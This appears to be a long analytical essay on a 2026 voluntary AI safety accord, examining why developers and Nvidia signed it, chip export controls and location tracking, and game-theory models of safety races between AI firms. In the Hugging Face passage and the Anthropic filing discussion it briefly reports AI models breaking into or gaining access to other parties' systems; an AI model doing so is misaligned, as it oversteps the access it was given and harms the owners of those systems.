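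The promise has since become somewhat more demanding. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the White House announced on 3 December dates it had agreed with the six companies. By 31 December 2026, they are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls and aim to have the board committee meet. The deadlines let outsiders notice if a company has done nothing. Outsiders still can't tell a demanding auditor from a lenient one, and "internal" standards may differ between companies.

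Giving up sales or money is stronger evidence that a company takes safety seriously than signing an accord. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. A developer that cared only about speed would have been reluctant to do that, though outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI expected to earn from the model or whether the model had other faults.

### What business customers can ask for

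Barnett and King note that the evidence for signalling comes from programmes that seem aimed at buyers and suppliers, such as the ISO management standards, for which outside auditors certify compliance. A certificate is useful to a buyer because a supplier must pass an audit to get it, and the buyer can go elsewhere if the supplier has none.

A business customer, such as a bank, that lets an AI agent work inside its systems needs to know whether the agent will stay within its permissions, how quickly the developer will report a failure, and who will pay for any damage. In its October filing for a share listing, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might gain access to other parties' systems and that people harmed by its models could sue, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

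The accord contains no direct answers to the bank's questions, but it may ensure that there is an audit report the bank can request. A large customer could make access to the report a condition of its contract, and the developer's willingness to show it would be a better signal than its signature on the accord. The idea that customers motivated the signing is an inference, as Zuckerberg and Amodei did not mention them in their reported remarks that day.

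### Companies about to sell shares

Several signatories were also trying to raise very large sums. On 28 September, the day before the signing, Reuters reported on a draft prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The company could raise as much as $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to a summary of the Reuters report in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In October, Meta announced a plan to raise nearly $100 billion in its first sale of new shares since it went public in 2012. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

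In the draft of its IPO filing, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". About 80 of the draft's 261 pages covered risks, and 48 described the business. When SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, its filing had about 38 pages on risks out of 277. The public version of Anthropic's filing, dated 26 October, has 93 pages on risks out of 335. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that this risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

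These warnings are partly routine. Companies about to go public commonly disclose many risks, as the IPO specialist Jay Ritter told CBS News, and a company that has warned its investors is harder to sue if the harm occurs. But Anthropic evidently thinks its reputation affects its value. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company lists Amodei's own reputation among the risks.

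Investors have little information to judge a developer's safety work. The draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending, although Anthropic said separately that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in one sample week in July. Investors know outside auditors and board committees from financial reporting, so the accord may reassure them even if they learn little from it about the models.

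Anthropic probably gains more from protecting the industry's reputation than from distinguishing itself through the accord. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company told investors its approach is "different" from a typical company's. A promise it shares with five others cannot support that claim. But an accident at a rival just before the share sale could be expensive for Anthropic. A 1.1% loss, like the one that spread among chemical firms after Bhopal, would take $22 billion off a $2 trillion valuation. Nobody has measured this effect for AI companies, and it could be much smaller or larger.

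OpenAI did distinguish itself when Altman said, as Basu reported, that the company would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Giving up or postponing a chance to raise money is costly, which makes the statement more credible than a signature on the accord. But the delay cost less than it appears to, because private investors were apparently willing to value OpenAI at about $1.4 trillion in the meantime. A company might also postpone a listing after a summer of bad publicity because it expected a poor price.

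### Zuckerberg's reasons and Meta's past

Zuckerberg gave the clearest reputational reason for signing. He wrote that the accord should give people more confidence, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he stressed at the White House that the public needs to trust that the technology works as intended. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) quotes him calling the document "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". This is consistent with wanting to protect a shared reputation, a goal for which wide membership matters more than strict terms. Huang also spoke of earning trust.

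Zuckerberg's explanation matters more because he seems to have started the project. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then sent a draft to other executives. Gold relied on one unnamed source, and two others confirmed the account. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that Politico supported it with information from five people familiar with the meeting.

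Meta had more to do to regain lawmakers' trust than a company known only for AI. Members of Congress had questioned Zuckerberg about election interference, privacy and the safety of children on social media. Meta suspended Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and later agreed to pay $22 million towards his presidential library to settle his lawsuit over the suspension. In 2026 it reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 states over harm to young users. That July it began an advertising campaign to persuade Americans that AI would improve their future, and Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with the same aim. The accord followed two months later and could have been part of the same effort.

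Zuckerberg's role is also consistent with a wish to avoid regulation. In mid-August, he told Trump that he opposed an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, according to Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic-language account of a Politico report. Six weeks later he was circulating voluntary terms. He would have needed much the same document to reassure the public as to avoid a regulator, so the fact that he wrote it does not show which aim mattered more to him.

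Signing beside Trump may also have pleased Republicans at the expense of Meta's standing with Democrats. By late October, senior Democrats in Congress were asking Meta about its spending on Trump's projects and its temporary shutdown of an anti-Trump Instagram account. Hindustan Times reports that some people at Meta have questioned whether its outreach leaned too far towards Republicans. Since the Democrats' victory in November, a safety promise with Trump's name on it may help Meta less in Congress than one negotiated with both parties.

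### Companies that share the gain without signing

Microsoft, Amazon and AMD did not sign the accord, but they also benefit if it makes people less afraid of AI. Non-members gained as much as members from the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, so improving the industry's reputation seems a poor reason for any single company to join.

Protecting the industry's shared reputation can be reason enough to sign an accord when signing costs little. Suppose there are ten companies, and each signature reduces every company's expected loss from an industry-wide scare by 1. If signing costs 0.5, a company gains 0.5 by signing, whatever the others do. The other nine also benefit, but that does not change its decision. Now suppose that under stricter terms each signature reduces every company's expected loss by 2 but costs the signatory 5. Each signature then reduces the industry's total expected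 loss by 20, but the company that signs loses 3. Shared reputation can therefore explain why six companies signed a light agreement, but it would not by itself lead them to sign a demanding one.

Barnett and King could not fully explain why chemical firms joined. They report a suggestion that large firms could press their suppliers to take part, since chemical firms buy heavily from one another. AI companies have similar ties. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from xAI's parent and at least $110 billion with Amazon over about ten years. Amazon therefore has a large stake in Anthropic's reputation but did not sign, so business ties alone were not enough to make it join.

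### How to tell whether the accord improved anyone's reputation

Researchers could separate the two gains with a survey, describing the accord to a random half of the respondents and then asking everyone how much they trust particular companies. If hearing about the accord raised trust in Google and Microsoft equally, it would be helping the industry. If it raised trust only in Google, which signed, it would be working as a signal. If it changed trust in neither, that would suggest people had discounted the promise.

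Contracts would provide evidence of whether customers value the accord. Buyers might name it in their procurement terms, ask to see the audit reports, or accept a developer's participation in place of their own checks. If buyers kept asking signatories and non-signatories for the same assurances, signing would have had little commercial value.

Share prices around 29 September are a poor test of investors' reaction to the accord because too much else happened. Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX and Google's parent all have listed shares, as do Microsoft, Amazon, AMD and Palantir. But Trump ruled out restrictions on AI that day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings, and Reuters had published details of Anthropic's prospectus the day before. Barnett and King discarded 15 accidents because other company news appeared at the same time. SpaceX had also been listed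 for less than four months, too short for their method of estimating a share's normal movements.

The next accidents will allow a better comparison. If the accord works as Responsible Care seems to have done, a failure at one signatory should harm the other companies less than a similar failure did in the summer of 2026. It would take many such failures to be confident whether the accord has this effect.

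## Why a chip supplier would sign

Nvidia made the same promises as the five frontier developers. The accord adds checks to the models that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI sell, but it does not cover processors, Nvidia's main product. Audits of AI models would cost Nvidia little, while a slowdown in training those models could cost it billions of dollars a quarter.

### Sales that depend on other signatories

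In the three months to 26 July 2026, the latest quarter reported when Huang signed, Nvidia had revenue of $96.2 billion, $89.0 billion of it from data centres (Nvidia, 2026). Some of this demand comes from the companies that signed alongside it. With its November 2025 results, Nvidia (2025) listed a partnership with OpenAI to install Nvidia systems that draw at least 10 gigawatts of power. Anthropic was to start with 1 gigawatt, and Nvidia also named Google Cloud and xAI as partners in building data centres.

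If developers slowed their training and data-centre orders fell by 10%, Nvidia would lose $8.9 billion of revenue a quarter. It keeps about 75 cents of each dollar after production costs, so its profit would fall by about $6.7 billion. If the accord's controls and audits cost Nvidia a hypothetical $100 million a year, the profit lost in one quarter would cover them for about 67 years. If signing lowered the chance of such a slowdown by half a percentage point, it would be worth about $33 million a quarter to Nvidia, more than the $25 million it cost.

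The loss could be larger, because Nvidia commits to buying memory and manufacturing capacity long before it sells the finished chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that these commitments rose from $279 billion in late July to $390 billion in late October. If orders fell sharply, Nvidia would still have to pay for supplies it might not be able to use.

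A pause in training might reduce Nvidia's sales only slightly, or not at all. Developers also need chips to run finished models for customers, and they could use the chips freed by a pause for that. Nvidia's results do not separate the two uses. Even so, the slower development that Amodei had called for threatened Nvidia's sales far more than anything in the accord, which sets no limit on the pace of development.

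### Investments, models and Hugging Face

Nvidia also owns shares in companies that depend on the AI boom. The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) describes how Huang reinvested the company's cash in cloud providers, suppliers and the industry's biggest labs. At the end of July, Nvidia held about $94 billion in listed shares and unlisted securities, up from $35 billion in January. Its accounts do not show how much of this is in AI developers. Gains on shareholdings made up about 17% of its pre-tax profit in those six months, so a public scare that lowered the value of AI companies could hurt Nvidia even before customers cancelled any orders.

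Nvidia has been nicknamed the "Bank of AI" for this role. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia without Jensen Huang, and what next for an industry* reports that investors worried in November about what would happen if Nvidia stopped funding the AI boom. In August, Nvidia had announced partnerships with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, intended to raise over $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure.

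Nvidia also develops models, so signing the accord commits it to something. Its models include the Nemotron family, Cosmos 3 for robots and other physical machines, and Alpamayo 2 Super for self-driving vehicles. Nvidia describes the last two as "frontier" models, and the accord addresses "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". But the accord does not define "frontier", so Nvidia could apply the four layers to all of its models or to very few.

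Nvidia also had a direct interest in the promise that models will not break into other systems. On 3 September, less than four weeks before the signing, it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, The Next Web reported. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. Both Nvidia and Hugging Face distribute open models, so restrictions on such models would affect them, but the accord contains none.

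### The rules Nvidia has more reason to fear

Nvidia needs the US government's permission to sell advanced chips to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of its H20 chip there. *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025) reports that Huang met Trump, testified before Congress and argued that export limits would push other countries towards Chinese chips. The administration reversed the decision in July, officially as part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, but insiders credited Huang.

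That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers if the US government received a 25% fee. The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators later blocked most of those sales.

Nvidia had other reasons besides export licences to stay close to the president. Trump said in July 2025 that he had once planned to break Nvidia up, until aides told him how hard it would be. Huang later helped to pay for Trump's new White House ballroom. Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is Trump's biggest ally in tech* describes a press session in October 2025 at which Huang mentioned the president in almost every answer. Because Trump's decisions can affect Nvidia so much, the company has a good reason to sign an accord when he hosts the ceremony.

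The value of the Chinese market to Nvidia is hard to state in one figure. In August, Nvidia told investors that its forecast assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China. Yet Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that customers headquartered in China supplied $7.9 billion, or about 8%, of its revenue in the quarter to July. That figure can include less advanced products and equipment that Chinese companies use abroad.

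Chinese companies also rent data centres abroad that use Nvidia chips. On 17 November the Commerce Department announced plans to limit how many advanced chips reach parts of Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

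### Chips that report where they are

Smugglers have bought restricted chips legally in third countries and shipped them on to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require makers of advanced chips to check where the chips are and report suspected diversion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one method. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server.

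Nvidia's public position on smuggling has changed. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By October Nvidia described the known diversion as insignificant.

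Nvidia's position on tracking was less clear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March as untested and possibly unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) adds that, according to Foster, they never put this in writing, and that Nvidia did not confirm it.

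Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a licence to operate advanced processors. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. This would go further than the Chip Security Act, under which the government would know where a chip was, because licensing could let the government decide who may use one. Depending on the conditions attached, licensing could limit AI development by limiting computing power.

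Congress moved towards tighter chip rules after Huang resigned on 12 November, following reports of two affairs. One was with an executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore that US authorities were investigating over suspected chip smuggling. Observer noted that nobody had accused Huang or Nvidia of illegal sales. He returned as chief executive after 11 days.

On 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The White House had worked with lawmakers on the measures but had not endorsed them by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

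| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 | Nvidia's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department export controls | Restrict sales of advanced chips to China and, under the November plan, shipments to parts of Southeast Asia | China controls in force; further limits announced | Long resisted tighter controls; on 30 November signalled openness to limits on exports to US adversaries |
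| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more say over chip exports, making later loosening harder | Cleared for the defence bill | No separate position reported |
| Chip Security Act | Require location checks and reports of diversion | Cleared for the defence bill | Trade body opposed it; on 30 November Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking technology |
| Match Act | Press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China | Cleared for the defence bill | None reported; the bill would not directly restrict Nvidia's sales and could hinder Chinese rivals |
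| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese firms' use of chips in overseas data centres | Proposed | None reported |
| Licences to operate advanced chips | Make each chip verify a licence before connecting | Foster plans a bill for 2027 | None reported |

The accord mentions none of these measures, and no source reports that Nvidia bargained for the omission. A simpler explanation may be that safety pledges for developers leave out chips because governments already decide who can buy them. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which seven companies accepted before Nvidia joined, also dealt with AI systems and had no terms on chip sales.

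Nvidia would still have had reason to object if someone had proposed such terms. In 2025 it led the lobbying against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Congress left the act out of that year's defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the act, put Nvidia's spending at $5 million. Some of the American companies that could have gained from the act signed the accord with Nvidia.

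### Huang's reasons and his dispute with Amodei

Huang's stated reason for signing was trust. "Trust and innovation are not in conflict," he said at the White House, and added that safety is how trust is earned, Basu reports. He told reporters afterwards that the industry would have to invent some technologies to make AI more capable and others to make it safer, according to NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026). If safety is mainly an engineering problem of this kind, developers can work on it without slowing down, which suits a company that sells them chips.

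Huang had shown less concern earlier that month. "There were incidents, and those incidents, thankfully, did no harm," he said in Scotland. He also argued that predictions of catastrophe had no scientific basis, and that model developers, not chip makers, were responsible for securing their products. The accord's opening principle, that each company is responsible for "its own technology", fits that view, so he could sign without accepting any responsibility for what customers do with Nvidia's chips.

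Huang also openly disagreed that the danger calls for new laws, and said in September that he wanted none. At the White House lunch, just after the executives had agreed to sign, he and others questioned Amodei about his public warnings. Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. This account of the lunch comes from people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Stan (2026) notes in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* that her outlet had not verified it.

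Huang and Amodei could both sign the accord because it does not require signers to share Amodei's view of the danger. It calls for companies to monitor models and fix faults, which is sensible whether the worst outcome is a lawsuit or a catastrophe. According to Axios reporting that Stan cites, Huang also led the push to call AI "super intelligence" and corrected himself when he said "AI". He evidently cares how the public sees the technology, whatever he thinks of the warnings.

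### AMD did not sign, and Nvidia had signed before

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended the meeting but did not sign, although a fall in developers' spending would also hurt AMD and the Chip Security Act would apply to chip makers generally. These interests cannot explain why Nvidia signed unless Nvidia had more at stake.

Nvidia probably had enough of the market to profit from signing. Mukherjee put its share of the market for AI chips at more than 90% in 2025. Suppose a chip maker's signature would save the chip industry $1 billion in profits by calming the public, and that complying would cost the signatory $100 million. A company with 90% of the market would gain $900 million and should sign. One with 5% would gain only $50 million, less than the cost, and should let its larger rival sign instead.

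But signing might have required almost nothing of AMD. The accord's duties concern frontier models, so a chip maker without any would have had little to promise or do. Nvidia had models that it called frontier, and Stan reports that Huang had helped gather support for the text before the lunch, so it would have been awkward for him not to sign.

Nvidia's willingness to sign doesn't depend on Huang's friendship with Trump, since the company also joined the Biden administration's commitments in September 2023. Seven other companies joined at the same time, and none of them signed the 2026 accord. The 2023 commitments included testing before release, partly by independent experts, and public reports on what AI systems could and could not do. In those respects Nvidia promised more in 2023 than in 2026. However, a company that needs export licences has a reason to cooperate with any president.

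### How much weight each motive can bear

The best-supported explanation is that Nvidia signed because the promise required little of it and pleased the White House. This fits both signatures, the light terms, and Nvidia's dependence on government decisions. Any political benefit was limited. Trump called Huang "an honorable guy" on 8 November, but nine days later his administration announced the restrictions on Southeast Asia.

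Nvidia may also have signed to protect demand, since it had so much revenue to lose. The evidence for this motive is less direct, because no source reports that Huang gave it as a reason. Signing would also protect demand only if the accord made a slowdown less likely. Trump had already rejected a slowdown before the executives signed, so their signatures may have changed little.

Huang's concern for trust could still be real. Accidents can delay the launches and projects that create demand for chips, and OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model the day before the signing. Before the accord, Nvidia and other companies had also formed the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose stated aim was to advance AI safety and security. A chip supplier can sincerely want safer models because unsafe ones are bad for sales, in which case concern for trust and the wish to protect demand would lead it to act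 the same way.

A costly safety measure that Nvidia took without pressure would be stronger evidence of concern, but its decision to require chip tracking seems to have come under pressure. Tracking addresses smuggling rather than model safety, though Nvidia had more to lose on smuggling. If Foster's account is right, Nvidia could have required tracking earlier. It announced the requirement on 30 November, after the Senate had put the Chip Security Act in its defence bill and three days before senators questioned Huang on television.

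## Why rivals hold back on safety when they act alone

Nvidia can sell chips whichever AI developer is ahead, but the five frontier developers that signed the accord compete for the same customers. Each therefore has to consider what it would lose by being more careful than the others. A developer can want a safer industry and still cut its own precautions. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains why this happens and when it stops.

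### Two developers, careful or fast

Suppose two developers can each be careful, testing models thoroughly and delaying those that fail, or fast, releasing sooner and accepting more risk. The table shows one developer's profit, in invented units. Its rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 8 | 1 |
| **Developer is fast** | 10 | 4 |

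If the rival is careful, the developer earns 10 by going fast instead of 8, because it wins customers while the rival is still testing. If the rival is fast, going fast earns the developer 4 instead of 1. Going fast is better in both cases, and the same is true for the rival, so both go fast and earn 4 when they could each have earned 8 by being careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when neither developer is reckless and both believe AI is dangerous.

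Even after both developers promise to be careful, each can gain 2 by breaking its promise while the other keeps to it. The promises hold only if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty is at least 2. The penalty must therefore be at least 4 if auditors catch half of all violations, and at least 20 if they catch one in ten. The accord has auditors but no penalties, so better auditing alone would not remove the incentive to break the promise.

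An expected penalty of 2 is enough only when each developer trusts the other to be careful. A developer that expects its rival to go fast gains 3 by going fast too, so the expected penalty has to reach 3 before being careful is the best choice whatever the rival does.

### Rivals that meet again

AI developers release one model after another, so they can respond to a rival that cheats. Suppose both stay careful until one goes fast, after which both go fast for good. The cheat gains 2 in the first period and then loses 4 in every later one, because it earns 4 instead of 8. Let *δ* be the weight a developer gives to the next period's profit compared with this period's. Staying careful pays if

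2 ≤ 4*δ* + 4*δ*² + 4*δ*³ + … = 4*δ* / (1 − *δ*)

which is true when *δ* is at least one third. A developer that values a dollar next year at 90 cents today easily passes this test, so two patient rivals could keep a promise that nobody enforces.

But *δ* also depends on whether there will be a next period. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that someone will win the race this year and that cooperation will then be worthless. The weight falls to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the developer does better by cheating. A developer who expects an early winner may also place more value on being first. If going fast alone earned 20 instead of 10, the weight would have to reach three quarters to sustain cooperation. An executive who expects superintelligence within a year or two therefore has less reason to keep a promise than one who expects decades of competition.

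Slow detection has a similar effect. If the rival takes two periods to notice cheating, the cheater gains its extra 2 twice before the punishment starts, and the weight on the future must be at least about 0.58 for cooperation to last.

### When going fast alone does not pay

Now suppose accidents are expensive for a developer that goes fast alone, because it may have to compensate victims and may lose customers to its careful rival. Its payoff falls from 10 to 7, and the other payoffs stay the same.

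If the rival is careful, being careful now earns 8 and going fast earns 7, so neither developer wants to cheat, even without a penalty or the threat of future punishment. But if the rival goes fast, going fast still earns more than being careful (4 rather than 1). Both developers may therefore go fast simply because each expects the other to.

Each developer needs assurance that its rival will be careful. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or go fast earns 4.5 on average by being careful and 5.5 by going fast, so it goes fast. It should be careful only if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will be.

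A voluntary agreement without penalties does very little when a firm that alone moves fast earns 10. When that firm earns 7, the same agreement could change what both developers do, provided they believe each other. So the accord's value depends partly on how much an accident costs the company responsible.

Writers on AI races disagree about these payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that supporters of a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It objects that they may overestimate the gain from winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If this is right, racing can be against a competitor's own interests, even without counting the harm to the public.

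Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described five conditions that favour cooperation among AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Each corresponds to something in the two-developer game:

- **High trust:** each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** the payoff when everyone is careful (8) is high.
- **Low exposure:** a company that is careful alone does not lose much, so the 1 is higher.
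- **Low advantage:** a company that goes fast alone does not gain much. This is the change from 10 to 7.
- **Shared downside:** the payoff when everyone goes fast (4) is low.

Changing any one of the four payoffs to favor caution reduces the trust a company needs before it will be careful. In the version where a lone fast firm earns 7, a developer must be 75% sure that its rival will be careful too. If a lone careful firm earned 3 instead of 1, the developer would need to be only 50% sure. Raising the payoff for both being careful from 8 to 10 would have the same effect, as would lowering the lone fast firm's payoff from 7 to 5 or the payoff for both being fast from 4 to 2. Insurance for a company that delays a release, or a customer's promise to wait for it, could therefore help even if it didn't make the companies trust each other more.

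### A race that one team wins

Real developers choose among many levels of safety, and more than two are competing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

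A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much skill decides the race. When *µ* is small, the teams are close together, so a team can easily overtake others by skimping on safety.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by *µ*. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1-in-*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds risk. These effects balance when

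*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety, while a larger role for skill increases it.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins and only has to move fast enough to keep the runner-up from challenging it. It sets its safety level at its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. When enmity is 1, a team with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. At the same enmity, a team with a lead of 1 or more takes every precaution.

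Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for some illustrative values:

| Role of skill (*µ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

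Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only teams with low capability take risks, and such a team is less likely to win when five teams compete. In the table, the risk falls from 2% to 0.5%.

Information about capabilities also usually adds to the danger, and teams that know no one's capabilities, including their own, are always at least as safe as teams that know more. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own, as in the third row.

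Later work gives some support to the result about the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. By this logic, if an accord covers only some developers, the others still add to the pressure for speed.

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with a single winner. Today several developers sell competing models, and a company that comes second can still earn a great deal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for this in a model of two countries, where the loser of a race that ends safely gets a payoff of 1 − *W*, and *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is small, being first is worth little more than being second, and even a purely selfish country may prefer a moratorium.

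### Firms that can slow down and watch each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. The danger can grow as the firm gets further ahead.

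A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own models improve and falls at rate *β* as its rival's improve. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and *λ* a measure of how dangerous it is to race. Fudenberg and Koh found that:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race. They can't sustain a permanent slowdown to the pace of safety.
- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, the firms may either race or keep to the pace of safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
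- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping pace with safety is stable and constant racing is not.

The lower limit is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down together. The upper limit is larger because a firm that slows down alone also falls behind its rival.

In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and *λ* is 0.9. Two equally advanced firms would each earn 0.4 per unit of initial profit if both kept to the pace of safety, and about 0.345 if both raced. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 0.340. Both firms would therefore earn more by slowing down together, but neither wants to slow down alone. This resembles the two-developer game with a payoff of 7, in which assurance is enough.

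Patience and faster safety research both make a slowdown easier to sustain. A leader may also pause while its rival catches up, but only if its AI development is not already too far ahead of safety. Otherwise, the wait would be so long, and expose the firm to so much risk, that it prefers to keep its lead. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profit firms would lose in a disaster, so a firm that also cared about the public would be easier to restrain.

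If firms can hide their newest models for a time before deploying them, a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. In the middle range of danger, if the risk stays below the upper limit however far ahead the firms get, cooperation lasts only if the delay is short enough. If racing is dangerous enough, cooperation lasts however long the delay is.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. The results differ because a team in a single race can use what it knows about a rival only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, while firms that compete repeatedly can use it to catch cheating and respond. Sharing information about capabilities is therefore more likely to help if developers expect the competition to continue, and more likely to hurt if they think the next model will decide it.

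*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, the danger that each firm imposes on the others, and the contest to get ahead. An agreement could reduce the last two, but it can't make a company more patient. A developer that badly needs revenue this year might therefore go too fast even without rivals.

Most of these models have two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models a race between two identical players, but acknowledges that the real race may include many companies and countries. Its players learn about safety at the same fixed rate, whereas real developers choose how much to spend on safety research. Such models can show how rivalry might lead to unsafe choices, but they can't measure how dangerous the actual race is.

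### What people do in a laboratory race

Experiments can test whether people behave as these models predict. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a two-player game designed by Domingos and Han. In each round, a player chooses "Safe" and advances by 1, or "Unsafe" and advances by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Over the average race of nine rounds, a player who always chooses "Safe" advances 9 and one who always chooses "Unsafe" advances 13.5. Each unsafe choice also raises the player's risk of losing everything at the end.

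In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices and to their own position, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. In the simplest prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, going fast is always best, whatever the rival does. The experiment suggests that a company losing ground may be the hardest to keep in a voluntary agreement. But the participants played a simple game with clear odds, while a company has engineers, directors and lawyers who may disagree about the risk.

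### Competitor clauses

Some of the developers' safety policies include a competitor clause, which lets the company relax a safeguard if rivals proceed without one. These clauses are evidence that developers worry about being careful alone.

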